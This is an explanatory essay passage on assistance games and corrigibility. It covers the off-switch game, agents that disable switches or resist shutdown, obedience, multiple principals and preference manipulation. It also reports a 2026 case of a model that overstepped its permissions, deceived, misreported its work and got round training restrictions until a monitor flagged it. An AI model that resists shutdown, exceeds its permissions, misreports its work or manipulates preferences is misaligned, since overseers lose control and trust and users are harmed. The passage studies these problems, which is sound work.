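Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero, so an agent with μ = 2 loses 1 point by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the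 agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

An agent can be less useful if its designers make it too uncertain. Suppose the action is good 90% of the time and the person errs 20% of the time, so acting is worth 8 points on average and waiting is worth 7. An agent that thinks the action has only a 60% chance of being good will wait, and the person will lose a point. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

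The game also has no penalty for asking. If the person lost 5 points by being interrupted, waiting for a perfect decision would be worth 1 point, and the agent would do better to act without asking.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only by waiting for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the agent has other sources of information, it may disable the switch, study the person, and then decide for itself.

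Suppose the action is the same as before and the person errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. Suppose also that the agent could instead disable the switch, read the person's old messages, and judge with 95% accuracy whether the action is good. By the same formula, this is worth 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5. The agent would therefore rather disable the switch, even though it is still quite unsure what the person wants when it does so.

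This objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. The agent defers because it expects to learn from the person. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and an agent that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start.

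The usual reply is that an agent that is right 95% of the time should overrule a person who is right 90% of the time, because the person then gets more of what they want. This is true if the agent has estimated its own accuracy correctly. If it is actually right only 70% of the time, its plan is worth 3 points, 2 fewer than deferring, and the person can no longer stop it.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether designers can give the agent a prior and a model of human behavior that lead it to the right goal. If they can, the agent does little harm when it stops deferring to people. But people who worry about shutdown want the switch because they doubt that designers will get the prior and the model right, and making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't remove the need to get them right.

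Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would presumably welcome information about it. But if every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, no amount of evidence will lead it to a goal without them.

### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have this effect. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The goal parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty agent calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and it doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

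This agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. The error and a θ of 1 occur together 5% of the time, so the loss of 50 points lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The pair can never earn more than 2 points, so the person can expect an overall loss whatever they do.

Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help. The agent treats the order as more evidence about θ, but carrying on looks better to it than shutting down whichever of the two values θ has. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the reward are sound.

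Carey then considers an agent hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky route anyway. Working agents earn 1 point and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the order would work, it will.

Designers could try to remove this motive by rewarding the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is large, agents that work properly also shut down and are useless. A subtler option, *utility indifference*, gives the agent the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. In Carey's version, a trivial difference in reward then determines whether the agent accepts shutdown. It accepts if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids shutdown if it can gain slightly by taking the switch apart and using the pieces for something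 else.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code people can verify, and that the rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove it. The module would have to work even when the prior and the reward function contain errors. Carey thinks such an agent could be described within an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

An agent with a correct set of possible goals can still fail to accept correction. In the block game, a person who wants the less likely shape cannot correct Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's literal agent, because the available actions don't give it strong enough evidence.

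### Should the agent always obey?

Since reasoning about the goal can go wrong in many ways, designers might prefer an agent that does whatever the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the drawbacks of such an agent. In its model, the person gives an order in each round and the agent decides whether to follow it. The paper compares an agent that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate the goal, then does what seems best.

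If the second agent has accurate models and acts on its average belief about the goal, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise the second agent gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when that order is the best available action. When the person makes more mistakes, the agent has more room to improve on their orders, but it takes longer to learn from those orders because they are noisier evidence.

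This advantage can disappear when the agent's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot knows that its owner cares about dust and speed, but its model doesn't include noise. The owner tells it to stop because a baby is asleep. No combination of preferences about dust and speed makes stopping the best action, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and keeps vacuuming. In the researchers' simulations, agents with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than an agent that always obeyed.

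Extra features had the opposite effect. A robot that also considers irrelevant things, such as the colour of the carpet, can find a possible reason for more of the orders it gets, so it obeys more often. It still learned to outperform the obedient agent. Designers who aren't sure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the agent's model. The agent obeys its first few orders (ten, for example) and checks whether a goal estimated from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the model is adequate, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the agent obeys every order from then on. In simulations, this agent did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

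The test relies on estimating the goal by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the goal that makes the orders most probable and ignores the prior. This method is also robust to a wrong estimate of how often the person errs, at least for the kind of errors in the model. The agent that would be optimal with perfect models lacks this robustness, so it may be riskier in practice.

Carey objects that an agent with certain errors would still pass the test. Suppose the agent represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will keep ordering "that action", passes with a perfect score, and then performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every shutdown order.

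Milli and colleagues recommend that, for now, designers "err on the side of obedience". This seems sensible, because an agent that disobeys can improve on the person's orders only if its models are good enough, and nobody can yet check that for a complicated agent. Carey's module overrides the agent only when the person orders a shutdown, so the agent could still question other orders.

### When the person and the agent know different things

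The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The person and the agent each make their own observation before the agent decides whether to act, wait or switch itself off. Both still get the same reward, and the person makes no reasoning errors.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, but the agent doesn't. The agent has a piece of code that will do the job on one version only. It can tell which version the code is for, but the person can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

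| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. A person with version 1.0 can expect (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 can expect 2, so they agree. The average over both versions is 1 point.

The pair does better if the agent runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code. The person then refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best pair of policies, so an agent that maximises the shared reward will sometimes act without giving a perfectly rational person the chance to stop it.

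If the agent asks only about newer code, a person with version 1.0 can infer from being asked that the code is newer, and can refuse without ever blocking older code that would have worked. The person learns nothing from being asked if the agent asks about everything.

Two extreme cases are simple. If the person knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always wait without losing any reward. If the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait. One might therefore expect an agent to wait more often as the person learns more, but Garber and colleagues show that this can fail. In another version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

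| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best agent always asks before running the code. The person agrees only with version 2.0, and the pair averages 1 point. If the person can see the whole number, the best agent runs code A at once and asks only about code B. The person refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with the other two, and the average rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. Asking about both types would have averaged 7/6. The agent does better to ask only about code B because the better-informed person makes better use of that question.

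Giving the agent less information can also make it wait less often, and so can letting it send more messages if it still can't tell the person everything it has seen. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the agent from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

If the agent can report everything it has observed, however, it can always wait without losing reward. In the first example, the agent only needs to label the code "older" or "newer" before waiting. The person then makes the right choice every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2 points. This gives designers a reason to make agents explain what they are asking about, though a person may not have time to read everything a more capable agent knows.

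These surprising effects can occur even when the person ignores the fact that the agent asked and decides based on their own observation. With such a person, more information can even lower the pair's reward, which would give the agent a motive for observation interference.

Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids shutdown only when this maximises the person's reward is still a concern, because the reward function may not capture everything the person wants. For example, the person might accept a slightly lower score to have the final say, but a score based only on deleted files and crashed computers leaves out that preference.

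The model covers a single round in which asking carries no penalty. The researchers leave open how often games like their examples occur in practice. In a longer game, an agent might have further reasons to avoid shutdown, since it could use the extra time to learn or to finish other work.

### What developers reported in 2026

Some developers have reported agents that go ahead without asking. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model had problems with "scope authorization". It carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately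 what it had or hadn't done.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off like the one in the off-switch game. In an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, she said that developers have to balance keeping a model within its scope against avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on laziness but fell short on staying within its scope.

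On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access during training found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later.

None of these models is known to have been trained in an assistance game, so the reports don't confirm or refute the theory. They also describe agents that exceeded their permission, which is different from resisting shutdown. A model may act without asking permission because its training rewarded finished tasks and gave it little reason to check first.

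## What if the goal belongs to several people or changes?

An agent that accepts correction still has to know whose correction to accept. Two people who share a robot may give it opposite orders, or one person may give an order on Monday and withdraw it on Friday. The assistance game leaves out both cases because it has only one person, whose goal parameter θ never changes. It also assumes that a reward function can express what the person wants.

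### Several people and one agent

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the model to any number of people, each with a private reward function. The agent maximises some combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the reward of whoever is worst off. But each person tries to maximise only their own reward, so they no longer fully share a goal with the agent and may gain by misleading it.

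Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a cooking robot. Each person names a dinner, and the robot cooks the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Ana values curry at 0.5, pizza at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. She expects Ben to name pizza and Chloe to name soup.

| Ana names | The robot cooks | Ana's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | Curry, pizza or soup, with equal probability | (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33 |
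| Pizza | Pizza | 0.40 |

Ana does better by naming pizza, although she prefers curry. If she expected Ben to name curry, she would do better to be honest. The robot sees only the vote, so it can't tell whether Ana likes pizza best.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may have any preferences, every such rule either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets someone gain by misstating their preferences. Gibbard later proved a similar result for rules that use chance. Some of these still make honesty everyone's best strategy, such as drawing a name from a hat and letting that person choose dinner, but then the robot ignores what the other two want.

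People can also mislead an agent through their actions. In a simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, two people each demonstrated a route across a grid, and the agent inferred a single reward function from both routes. One person liked two features of the grid about equally. This person did best by taking their honest route when their partner cared only about the first feature, but did better by taking a misleading route when their partner cared only about a third feature. A computer can find such a misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of calculating one does little to prevent this.

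### Making people live with their choices

The impossibility results apply when a vote or a demonstration has little effect on the person apart from its influence on the agent. Suppose instead that the robot first cooks each person the dinner they name, then uses the same three choices as votes for a shared dinner. Ana now expects 0.83 (0.5 + 0.33) from naming curry and 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4) from naming pizza, so she names curry.

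Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, work out how much this helps with three voters and three options. If all ways of dividing 1 point among the options are equally likely, a third of people would have a reason to misstate their preferences in some situation when votes have no other effect. When people also live with their own choice, the share falls to a ninth. (The earlier paper gives a ninth as the share whose reason to mislead disappears, but the geometry supports the later version.)

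How well the method works depends on how much people care about the direct result of their own choice. Let β be the weight of that result relative to the agent's later action. In the dinner example, β is the number of dinners Ana chooses for herself for each shared one. She is honest if

β × (0.5 − 0.4) > 0.4 − 0.33

which means β must be above about 0.67. If she valued the three dinners at 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18, naming pizza would lose her only 0.02 each time, and β would have to be above 3.3. For a single choice like this one, honesty is always the best policy, whatever the voting rule, if

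β > M/γ

where M is the largest possible reward and γ is the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and their next-best option. With M = 1 and γ = 0.1, more than ten dinners of one's own for each shared one are enough. (The paper defines M as the largest reward for one step. In a task with many steps it should probably be the largest total, because one misleading step can change everything the agent does later.)

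The method therefore suits people who have clear favourites and care a lot about their own choices. It helps little when a short demonstration determines what an agent will do for years. It also fails if people lose nothing by misleading the agent, or even enjoy it. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences for the writer.

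Like Tay's users, the raters in RLHF usually don't have to live with the answers they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that pooling the choices of many raters is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes that a safer method would have to prevent any rater from getting a model they like better by rating according to false preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows a small gain, ε.

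Honest choices may still not reveal the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but it is neither person's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose letting people choose repeatedly. Each person's choice is carried out only the first time they make it, so they choose their favourite first, then their next favourite, and so on. The agent gives more points to earlier choices, then picks an option at random, usually with better odds for options with more points.

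The guarantee for this method is weak. With m options, the best possible total could exceed the expected total by a factor that grows like √(m log m), which is about 21 for 100 options, ignoring constants. According to a calculation based on the published algorithm, the agent in the two-person example would pick the compromise only about 30% of the time. The ideas in both papers were tested only in simulations.

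### When the agent's help changes the goal

A similar problem can arise with one person, because what they want now may conflict with what they will want next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which θ can change during the task and the agent can influence how it changes.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses what to show a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. But seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. Suppose that showing him none is worth 0. Over ten rounds, the scores depend on which version of Bob does the rating:

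| Preferences used for scoring | Conspiracies in every round | None |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier (Bob at the start) | −1,000 | 0 |
| Current (Bob in each round) | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Later (Bob at the end) | 1,000 | 0 |

Scoring by current preferences allows the agent to convert Bob, since nine good rounds outweigh a bad one, and converting him becomes worthwhile from the third round. Scoring by later preferences allows it even if there is only one round, because the converted Bob also approves of his conversion. An agent scored this way has a general reason to win people over, much like the agents that learned to manipulate their users' feedback.

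Scoring by earlier preferences protects Bob here, but it can also trap him. If he starts out as a believer, under this rule the agent should keep him one, and should win him back if he loses interest on his own. The rule also doesn't always preserve a person's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10. An agent that scores by his original ambition would encourage him to keep writing forever.

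The three rules agree when the goal stays fixed, but they can differ in real systems. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that count clicks to the rule based on current preferences, and standard RLHF to the one based on later preferences, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Developers who fit a reward model once and then train an agent on it for a long time may in effect be using earlier preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that deployed language models similarly keep following preferences from when developers collected the data.

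Forbidding the agent from ever influencing what people want would rule out some influence that many people would be glad of. Suppose the agent takes Bob running instead. He hates the first run and then comes to love it, with the same ratings of −100 and +100. A rule that uses only these ratings therefore can't permit one case and forbid the other.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, and each has problems of this kind. One rule makes the agent consider only the next step, so it has no reason to change the person for the sake of later rewards. But such an agent may use clickbait to get a click now, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see that it will lose the reader's trust.

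The most cautious rule lets the agent act only if every version of the person that could come about would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for some versions and worse for none. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The rule is harder to satisfy when the agent could change someone in many ways, because any one of the resulting versions can rule out its help.

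People sometimes say which of their preferences should count. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request was partly about how to treat the second, but the model can't directly represent a preference about one's own future preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this. Even then, somebody would still have to decide which request the assistant should follow, because Alice's second request was also about how to treat her first.

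These examples are hypothetical, and the analysis assumes that designers know exactly how people's preferences will change. Real agents would have to learn how preferences change, which makes the problem harder.

### Answering to the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't treat preferences as the final standard, because people form them from their values and reasons. Preferences are therefore evidence of what matters to someone. When a person's preferences conflict over time, the agent needs a norm to decide which to follow, since the preferences alone can't settle it. The agent's role is a natural place to look for that norm.

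For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one situation applies in another. If the person faces a hard choice between two careers, for example, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It lets the person's values develop but doesn't manipulate the person. It also respects other people, unlike the agent that froze a bystander to help its user.

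This approach can treat Bob's two stories differently because it takes into account how the agent changed him. Openly encouraging him to try running is probably acceptable for an assistant, while feeding him conspiracy theories is manipulation even if he approves afterwards. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values, and telling an agent not to manipulate people doesn't provide one.

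When a system affects several people, one proposal is to have them negotiate norms for each kind of system instead of adding up everyone's preferences. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the norms could give copyright holders a veto. This is a form of *contractualism*, the view that people should follow principles that everyone affected could reasonably accept. The voting theorems still apply to negotiated norms, though. If people choose among three or more possible norms by any formal procedure, some may gain by misstating what they want.

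Some evidence from people bears on these proposals, but only indirectly. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites findings that people use shortcuts to approximate contractualist reasoning when their decisions affect others, and proposes that AI systems do the same. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned a model on data from particular Reddit communities, and those communities preferred the results. This supports giving different groups different standards, but a community may like answers that outsiders would have good reason to reject.

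Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function is adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one consideration off against another. The building game is presumably one of these tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that RLHF already teaches norms to some extent, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

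The best reply from defenders of reward-based models is that designers can reward the agent for following the norms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that this is simple in principle. If the desired behaviour is a fixed action for each situation, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other expresses it exactly. Norms that depend on the past, such as keeping a promise, can fit this scheme if the description of the situation includes the promise. On this view, the disagreement is about what the reward should measure, and following norms is a better measure than approval.

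The reply is correct, but to write such a reward, someone must already know the right action in every situation. Designers usually want a reward that describes outcomes and leaves the agent to find the actions, but only some goals can be expressed this way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that such goals must meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number can't represent goals whose parts a person can't compare.

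When someone is choosing between two careers, for example, a reward for outcomes has to score one career above the other or score them equally. If they were equal, an extra £10 a year should settle the choice, but few people would choose a career that way. A reward for the assistant's conduct doesn't require scoring the careers, because the assistant can earn full marks for explaining both fairly. A judge would still have to decide whether the explanation was fair.
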